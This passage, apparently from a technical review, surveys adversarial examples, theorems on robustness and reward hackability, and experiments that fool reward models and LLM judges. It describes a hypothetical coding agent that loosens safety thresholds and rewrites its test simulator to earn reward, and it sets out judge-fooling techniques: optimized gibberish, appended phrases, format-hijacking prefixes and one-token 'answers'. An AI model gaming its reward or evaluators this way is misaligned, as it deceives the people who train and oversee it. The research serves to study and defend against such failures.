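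"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards accuracy and does not penalize a network for using such features.

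The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a classifier on images that all appeared to have the wrong label. For example, the researchers slightly changed a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat," though to a person it still looked like a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on normal, correctly labeled images.

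On CIFAR-10, the new network got 63.3% right when the targets were random, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for ordinary training. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next one, so anything visible in the images pointed to a wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

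Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Preetum Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with them, the new network failed to learn the real classes. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors of one network. Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment was a special case of learning from another model's mistakes, which can pass on much of what that model has learned. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had meant only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, not all of them.

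That narrower claim has held up well, and it matters for learned objectives. A non-robust feature is a real regularity in the data, so another network trained on the same data will probably learn it too, whereas more training might remove a quirk of one network. Shared features may be one reason why an ensemble of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked it.

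### Features that share directions

A newer explanation starts from how networks store information. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in the space of their internal activity. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely matter.

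An attacker can make small overlaps between features matter by activating many of the features at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the target, which the network can filter out as noise. Activating all 100 at that strength adds 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. More superposition generally made a network easier to attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these models superposition and vulnerability to attack each affected the other.

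Gorton and Lewis found indirect support in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on ordinary and robust versions of the network. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions used less superposition. A strong multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last layer they measured from 126 to 351. The one-step attack raised it only to 128, which they attributed to that attack being weaker.

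Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network. Even in the small networks, the amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features began to share a direction in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their superposition.

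The superposition account is compatible with much of the earlier work. It can explain the relabeling result, because an attack that works through overlaps activates combinations of useful features. It may also explain why making a network robust reduces its accuracy, since a network without superposition can represent fewer features. If superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, designers who want robust networks would have to build larger ones or accept less capable ones.

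### Searches that find real objects

Optimizing an image against a classifier can produce a recognizable object instead of nonsense if the classifier has been adversarially trained. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, started from blurry random images and followed the gradient of a class score, much as earlier researchers had done. With an adversarially trained classifier, this produced dogs, birds and other objects. Faint changes to the pixels have little effect on such a classifier, so the search must make large, visible changes to raise the score.

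Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated natural-looking images using CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a caption and had not been adversarially trained. They built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to a 224 × 224 grid, and optimized all the layers together instead of adjusting pixels separately. Changes to the coarse layers affect large areas at once, so the search tends to find shapes and shading before fine noise.

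This result is harder to reconcile with the argument about learned objectives. A plain pixel search would have found adversarial inputs, but a different search against the same kind of score led to good images. An optimizer's results evidently depend on how it searches as well as on the flaws in the score. A language model policy also searches in a structured way, since it starts out favoring sensible text.

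Using a generator that produces structured images does not always make the results recognizable, though. The pattern generator that Nguyen and colleagues used could produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to a website had already bred some with it by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often labeled those pictures correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues selected images by AlexNet's confidence instead, the same generator produced patterns that people could not recognize.

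A classifier that is robust to small changes may still draw the line between classes in a different place than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four highly robust classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They searched the outputs of an image generator, so the results contained object-like forms instead of static. Sixty people then each judged a share of 1,008 images, choosing between the two classifiers' labels for each image.

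None of the four classifiers matched people's choices noticeably more often than the others. On images that targeted it, each matched them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people predicted a person's choice with at least 85.0% accuracy. The classifiers' average was 50% by design, because the two classifiers in each comparison always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person's choice.

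Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training therefore seems to make classifiers partly match human vision but leave large gaps that a search can still find.

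### Whether the same images affect people

Images made to fool neural networks can also fool people, according to experiments summarized by Bartoldson and colleagues. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images made with ordinary networks could mislead people who saw them only briefly. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes to images made with adversarially trained networks misled people more easily, and that extra viewing time did not always help.

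The CIFAR-10 study found such cases too. For 39% of the 727 images that no longer clearly showed the original object, most raters made the same wrong choice as the classifier. Some of these images now clearly showed something else, such as a different animal. If an image has changed in that way, the classifier's answer is reasonable and the stored label is out of date.

People can also partly predict machines' mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images, so people can see at least some of the patterns that cause a network's errors when they look for them.

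All of these images came from searches against networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, and a person can't complete the millions of trials that a search without gradients might need. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may have adversarial inputs that experiments have been unable to find. The known effects on people are therefore a minimum, and they can't show how well human vision would resist an attack as thorough as those on classifiers.

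## Theorems on whether every learned objective must have adversarial inputs

The repeated failure of defenses is evidence that adversarial inputs are hard to remove, but only a proof could show that no defense will work. Several groups have looked for such proofs since 2018. Most of their theorems concern classifiers and small changes to typical inputs, so they don't directly apply to reward models.

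### Why a small region of error can be close to everything

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Removing the outer tenth of a ball's radius leaves 0.9³, or about 73%, of its volume in three dimensions, but only 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, of its volume in 500 dimensions.

Similarly, nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the heights of random points above the equator have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.045 in 500.

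Now suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of the surface. These errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a cap, such as one around the north pole. To cover 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere, the cap has to reach down to a height of 0.10, so a typical point, which lies near the equator, is only about 0.10 away from an error. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

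### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, turned this geometry into a test case. Their data were random points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point came from. They proved that for any model, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

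Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An error rate of 1%, for example, gives 2.33. The formula yields these distances:

| Error rate | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.060 |

For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 10,000, from the first row to the second, only doubles the distance to its errors.

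The researchers then trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For sixty networks of three designs, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors.

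One of the three designs could represent the correct boundary exactly. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong. The coefficient errors averaged out on random points, but an attacker could choose a point where they added up. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, further training produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps because it lowered the average loss while making the worst case worse.

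The theorem explains the weakness of real image classifiers less well. For handwritten digits, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In principle, a network with the same error rate could have errors much further away.

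### Theorems for other data, and their assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a broader result. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with each of its n pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With at least the following probability, the classifier either gets the image wrong already or gives a different label to some image within a distance ε:

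1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the peak density of the class. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube and rises as they cluster.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. For an image with 3,072 values, a change of length 1 could move each value by just 0.018. But if the images of the class fill only a smaller cube, with sides half as long, U is 2³⁰⁷² and the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 18.4. Spread evenly, a change of that length moves every value by 0.33, which is enough to turn one picture into another.

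The result therefore depends heavily on how spread out the data are. It also requires the classifier to label every point in the cube, so it doesn't cover a classifier that can answer "don't know", although an attacker can still push good images into that category. The theorem counts any nearby image with a different label as adversarial, even if the image now really belongs to the other class. It gives almost no information when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel value separately, as in RobustBench's most popular test.

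High dimension alone does not make images easier to attack. In "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the change needed to fool any possible classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image, so the larger images are no easier to attack in principle. CIFAR-10 photographs of almost the same dimension as the enlarged digits were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of the photographs. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

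*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this kind of geometric argument to networks with random weights. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What robustness costs

Other theorems leave robust classifiers possible but put a price on them, in accuracy, data or size.

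*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are almost pure noise. Suppose there are 10,000 noisy features, each shifted by 0.03 toward the correct label and with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can change the average shift from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

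They proved that in this problem, any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs correctly classifies a fraction of at most 19δ of attacked inputs. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the tradeoff comes from the problem and not from a shortage of examples. The noisy features are a simple case of the non-robust features in the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs.

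Robustness can also require more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. A single example was enough to learn a classifier with 1% ordinary error. To get 1% error under attack, the number of examples any learning algorithm needs grows roughly with √d, so 100 times as many dimensions require about 10 times as much data. The result depends on the kind of data. When every feature was +1 or −1, rounding each input to the nearer value before classifying it removed the need for extra data.

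Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower bound on the number of parameters a model needs to fit noisy data robustly. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which a function's output changes with its input. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level, L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, a model with 10 million parameters would have an L of at least about 10, ignoring constants. Lowering this bound to 1 would take a billion parameters.

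The proof starts with one fixed function. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can't often output both +1 and −1. At least one of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. If the n labels are random and include a fair share of each value, the chance that the function matches all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of functions must therefore be very large for one of them to match all the labels, and a larger family takes more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in a calculation they called highly speculative, that a robust ImageNet classifier would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters.

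This law assumes that the inputs show concentration of measure, that the labels are noisy and that the weights are not enormous. Designers can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the model fits the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower limit on L of the order of n^(1/d) for arbitrary data. With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is about 1.01, which is hardly a constraint. The paper also tries to connect the law to performance on new attacked inputs, a link that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

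### When a robust classifier exists

People recognize objects well despite small changes to an image, so some robust classifier of natural images seems to exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves a condition that the data must meet for this to be possible. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε, at least one class must have almost all its examples in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is because the safe points of a class are those at least ε inside its boundary and, as with the peeled ball, removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region leaves almost no volume.

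Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes mostly occupy separate regions more than 2ε apart. The classifier gives each region, plus a margin of ε around it, the label of that region's class. Small regions alone don't guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same one.

In one example, all of class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P on a sphere, with a density that rises without limit near P. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' formula for the sphere gives no information here because the peak density is infinite. In 500 dimensions, almost all of class 2 lies near the equator relative to P, about 1.57 from P. A boundary 0.8 from P would therefore leave nearly every example of either class at least 0.5 from an error.

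The two sets of results are compatible because they concern data with different distributions. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one from examples may still be very hard.

### From small changes to outputs anywhere

The possibility results are less reassuring for learned objectives because a policy trained against a reward model isn't limited to small changes. A classifier can be robust around every real image and still label all other images arbitrarily, and real images are a vanishingly small share of all possible images. A search without a distance limit, like the evolutionary one that produced static a classifier confidently labeled as digits, could still find errors among those other images.

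The impossibility results are also less conclusive here. When a label changes near a class boundary, the error in the underlying score may be tiny. A reward model could rank many pairs of similar answers wrongly without ever ranking a terrible answer above the best one. Text also consists of discrete words, so it doesn't resemble points spread through a cube.

Bubeck and Sellke's law applies better to reward models, because it covers functions with numerical outputs. But smoothness only limits how quickly a score can rise. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, an output a distance of 10 from the nearest training example could be overrated by 10 points.

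### What finite data leave open

A simpler argument applies directly to rewards. The training loss depends only on a reward model's scores for responses in the dataset, so raising its score for any other response from 0 to 1,000 wouldn't worsen its fit to the data. The data therefore can't rule out a very high score for a bad response outside the dataset.

Those scores must depend on how the model generalizes, because the data don't determine them. If engineers knew that the true reward was a weighted sum of ten measurable features, exact scores for ten suitable responses would determine all ten weights, and so the score of every possible response. The structure of a real reward model isn't this simple, but the model starts from a language model that already represents much of what text means. The argument shows that adversarial inputs are consistent with any finite dataset, but not that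 training produces them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out what follows if there is no generalization at all. In their model, every response has an independent true reward with a standard deviation of σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most that any policy can gain over its starting point is therefore

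σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

A limit on the policy's KL divergence can lower this cap further. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 65,000 comparisons and 4.4σ with 650,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a large reward model standing in for human judgment and smaller ones trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Growth with √(log M) fitted the results well, and clearly better than growth with M or √M. So extra data helped slowly, as predicted. But the curve's good fit doesn't show that the trained reward models failed to generalize.

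In this model, an unfamiliar response is only average. Optimizing a flawed reward wastes effort but does no harm unless unfamiliar responses are worse than the policy's earlier ones.

### Comparing whole policies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a substitute reward is completely safe to optimize. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, raising one reward can never lower the other.

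Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the substitute reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must make a definite choice about each room, this reward is unhackable, because a higher substitute score never means a lower true one. If the substitute reward counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

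Even the safe version fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, and another tosses a coin, cleaning just the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom reverses that ranking, giving the first 0 and the second 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value under either reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, any region where the frequencies can vary freely contains a pair of policies that they rank in opposite order. The result also holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic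 policies, because those sets contain such regions too.

For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable substitute that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but a reward model fitted to data may not be one. The policies that a real language model can represent fall between a finite list and the set of all policies. There are far too many to list, but a network with a trillion weights can express only a small part of the space of possible policies over 10^470 outputs. For infinite sets that cover so little of the space, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable substitute and one that doesn't.

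The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a reversal of 0.001 points the same as a disastrous one, and it includes pairs of policies that training would never visit. The paper concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable," but that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Catastrophe in a large space of outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove a result about the size of the harm. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator, risking a far worse blackout.

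They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is an untrained robot acting at random, which falls over and does little damage. The second is a highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward. It would rearrange the world to suit that reward, which would probably be much worse.

They then proved a lower limit on how much information about the designers' true preferences a reward must contain to keep a perfect optimizer above that threshold:

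information ≥ D / a

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin tosses. One coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the other's is close to the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward. The quantity a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. When a is small, dividing by it makes the requirement large, because most of the safe outcomes a designer might list will be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

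If the two chances of heads are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the reward needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so 65,000 comparisons would supply at most about 1/60,000 of that. But half a gigabyte is far less than the text used to train a language model, and any information about human preferences in that text would also count. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger requirements, in which specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

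As in Aouad and colleagues' model, the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances, which is a strong assumption. If "the grid keeps running safely" were one group, and a capable agent could almost always achieve some outcome in it, then a would be close to 1 and the requirement would be only a few bits.

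They also prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on the untrained baseline if designers limit optimization by the right amount. The catastrophe result applies to a reward fixed in advance and an agent that optimizes it perfectly. It does not cover cases where people keep correcting the reward, or where developers stop training early and deploy a frozen model, as they usually do.

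### What is proved, and for which objectives

| Class of objective | What the theorem establishes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier of the two spheres with a fixed error rate | In high dimensions, its errors are close to most points | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Any classifier that labels a whole sphere or cube, with spread-out data | Most examples are wrong or close to a different label | Shafahi and colleagues |
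| Any classifier for one constructed problem | Very high accuracy rules out robustness | Tsipras and colleagues |
| Any classifier learned from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds | Robustness needs more data | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Models that fit noisy labels too closely, with inputs that show concentration of measure | Smoothness needs many more parameters | Bubeck and Sellke |
| Classifiers for data in small, separate regions | A robust one exists | Pal and colleagues |
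| Any non-constant reward that doesn't rank all policies correctly, in a finite environment | It reverses the order of some pair of policies | Skalse and colleagues |
| Fixed rewards for outcomes with unrelated values | A perfect optimizer causes catastrophe unless the reward contains enough information | Marklund and colleagues |

None of these theorems proves that every learned objective scores some bad input above the good ones. Taken literally, that claim is false, because one of the networks trained on the two spheres learned to classify every point on them correctly. However, its design happened to match the problem, and it had unlimited data. Nobody can write down the correct form of a reward for good writing or advice, so we need experiments to find out whether a particular reward model has such inputs and how hard they are to find.

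## Attacks on reward models and model judges

Researchers can test a reward model by searching for bad text that it scores too high. Finding such text proves that this model has adversarial inputs, but a weak search may miss them.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This open reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how often reward models prefer the better answer. The attacker was a small language model that received only scores from its target. Training repeated four steps:

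1. The attacker reads a user's prompt and writes several responses.
2. A fixed rule replaces each token with another, which turns the responses into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as answers to the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker's higher-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers tried two replacement rules. One shuffled the vocabulary at random before training and kept that order throughout. Language models store tokens as numbers, so the other rule took the attacker's token numbers and looked them up in the reward model's different vocabulary.

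The attackers trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. For the test, they wrote eight responses to each of 100 other prompts. The researchers compared each response's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They also attacked a second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen3-8B.

| Responses | Llama model: mean score | Llama model: beat GPT-5 | Qwen model: mean score | Qwen model: beat GPT-5 |
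|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attacker, mismatched vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attacker, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response mixed repeated programming terms with fragments of several languages, and it scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

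The reward model correctly scores most gibberish low, but it greatly overrates some of it, and the attacker learned to produce that kind. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the attacker's high scores, because random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers. The shuffle doesn't explain them either, because before training the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5.

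Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the mismatched-vocabulary responses. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged above +30. Training rewarded the attacker only for complete responses, so it didn't push the attacker to make shortened ones score well. Because cutting a response also removes its ending, this test can't show whether the lower scores came from the shorter length or the missing ending.

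### How far ordinary training is from such text

The attacker had an advantage over an ordinary policy because it had no KL penalty and the replacement rule made it produce gibberish from the start of training. A normal chatbot would almost never write these strings.

Suppose a chatbot gave each token of one 2,048-token string a 1 in 1,000 chance. A policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats from the chatbot. A KL penalty of 0.002 points per nat would subtract 28 points from its score, which is more than the gibberish's average lead of 26 points over GPT-5.

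The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these reward models have adversarial inputs, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would find them. It also shows that a policy can move from low-scoring gibberish to very high-scoring gibberish in small steps, using a standard algorithm and no gradients from the reward model, so finding the high-scoring strings doesn't require a lucky guess.

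### Scoring every one-token answer

When responses are short enough, a search can cover all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

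The top answers were mostly reasonable. The smallest model ranked "love," "wonder" and "hope" highly, while another model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The worst errors were at the bottom of the rankings, where several names for minority groups appeared among slurs, violent words and fragments of code. One model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists." Christian and colleagues suggest that such names appear unusually often in the rejected answers used to train reward models. The low scores could teach a chatbot to avoid mentioning these groups.

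One experiment compared ten reward models' rankings of about 7,500 things, people and concepts with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a ranking website. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors, and two reward models agreed on about 78%. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors were not a representative sample, so some of their disagreement with the models may reflect their own tastes.

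To find longer answers, Christian and colleagues used the smallest model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. This search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, compared with about 4.6 for that model's best single token. The highest-scoring answers were often ungrammatical but still largely on topic. For a question about the worst thing ever, high-scoring answers called the matter subjective or debatable, and one also claimed to be the winner.

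These results look much less alarming than the gibberish, but the search covered a far smaller space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^10,460 possible responses of 2,048 tokens. The two studies also used different reward models and search methods, so length may not fully explain the difference.

### Small changes to ordinary answers

Reward models also make mistakes on text that is close to normal. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench and changed them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. For example, they paraphrased the text, added typos, put quotation marks around it or renamed variables in a program. They designed these changes by hand, without searching for a particular model's weaknesses.

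All ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy on altered inputs, and some alterations pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every wrong one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The reward models had apparently learned to rely partly on the format.

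*HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and an answer that imitates one of 13 known forms of reward hacking. The reward models fail badly on some of these forms.

A targeted search can go further than a fixed list of changes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. Their search tried 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps, a maximum of about 131,000 versions. Smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) also tests whether added tokens can raise the scores that process reward models give to invalid reasoning.

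### Early attacks on model judges

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was appended to. They built it one English word at a time, always adding the word that raised the average score most. The judge was FlanT5-xl, a three-billion-parameter model. For conversational replies, a four-word phrase raised the average overall score from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5.

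The attack was much weaker when the judge compared two texts. A phrase optimized for this setting raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to only 54%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a judge is harder to fool when comparing texts because the same phrase must work against many other texts. Some phrases that raised FlanT5-xl's scores also fooled larger judges, including GPT-3.5, though less reliably when those judges rated overall quality.

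Judges that compare responses soon proved vulnerable too. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, responses consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix found by random search raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

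Zheng and colleagues could only query the judge, and they tuned the prefix on ten public prompts rather than the benchmark's own. Their attack made the judge misidentify where the competing answers began and ended. This weakness differs from overrating an answer that was parsed correctly, but a policy in training could earn reward by exploiting either.

### What newer judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that can see the correct answer, which should make judging easier. They gave the judges ten nearly empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that only announces a solution. They had noticed the problem when a policy began to produce such phrases during training.

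On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses as correct 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them less than 1% of the time, although o1 accepted one of the responses 10.8% of the time on another set. Asking judges to reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help. Removing the question, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, helped considerably.

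*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such responses. It collected short strings to which a judge model assigned high probability and kept those that changed the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes." These strings had perplexities of 1 to 100, whereas strings from gradient-based attacks had perplexities of a million or more. At a perplexity of 10, each token has, on average, a 1 in 10 chance, so a seven-token string has a chance of 1 in 10 million. At a perplexity of a million, the chance is 1 in 10^42. If the policy assigns high probability to the same strings as the judge, ordinary training could plausibly produce the first kind of string but not the second.

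Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge accepted at least one string in place of an answer for more than 90% of the questions. This measure of success is generous, because one accepted string was enough and the pools of strings could contain hundreds. Adding a string to a complete but wrong solution worked less well. It succeeded 58.1% of the time on average against Omni-Judge, a specialized judge, at most 27.5% against the general-purpose judges, and never against two other specialized judges.

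Filtering out suspicious strings helped only some judges. Removing strings with special symbols, formatting markers or words such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's error rate from 30.4% to 1.4% in the replacement test. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused errors. A one-word acknowledgment caused an error on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the set.

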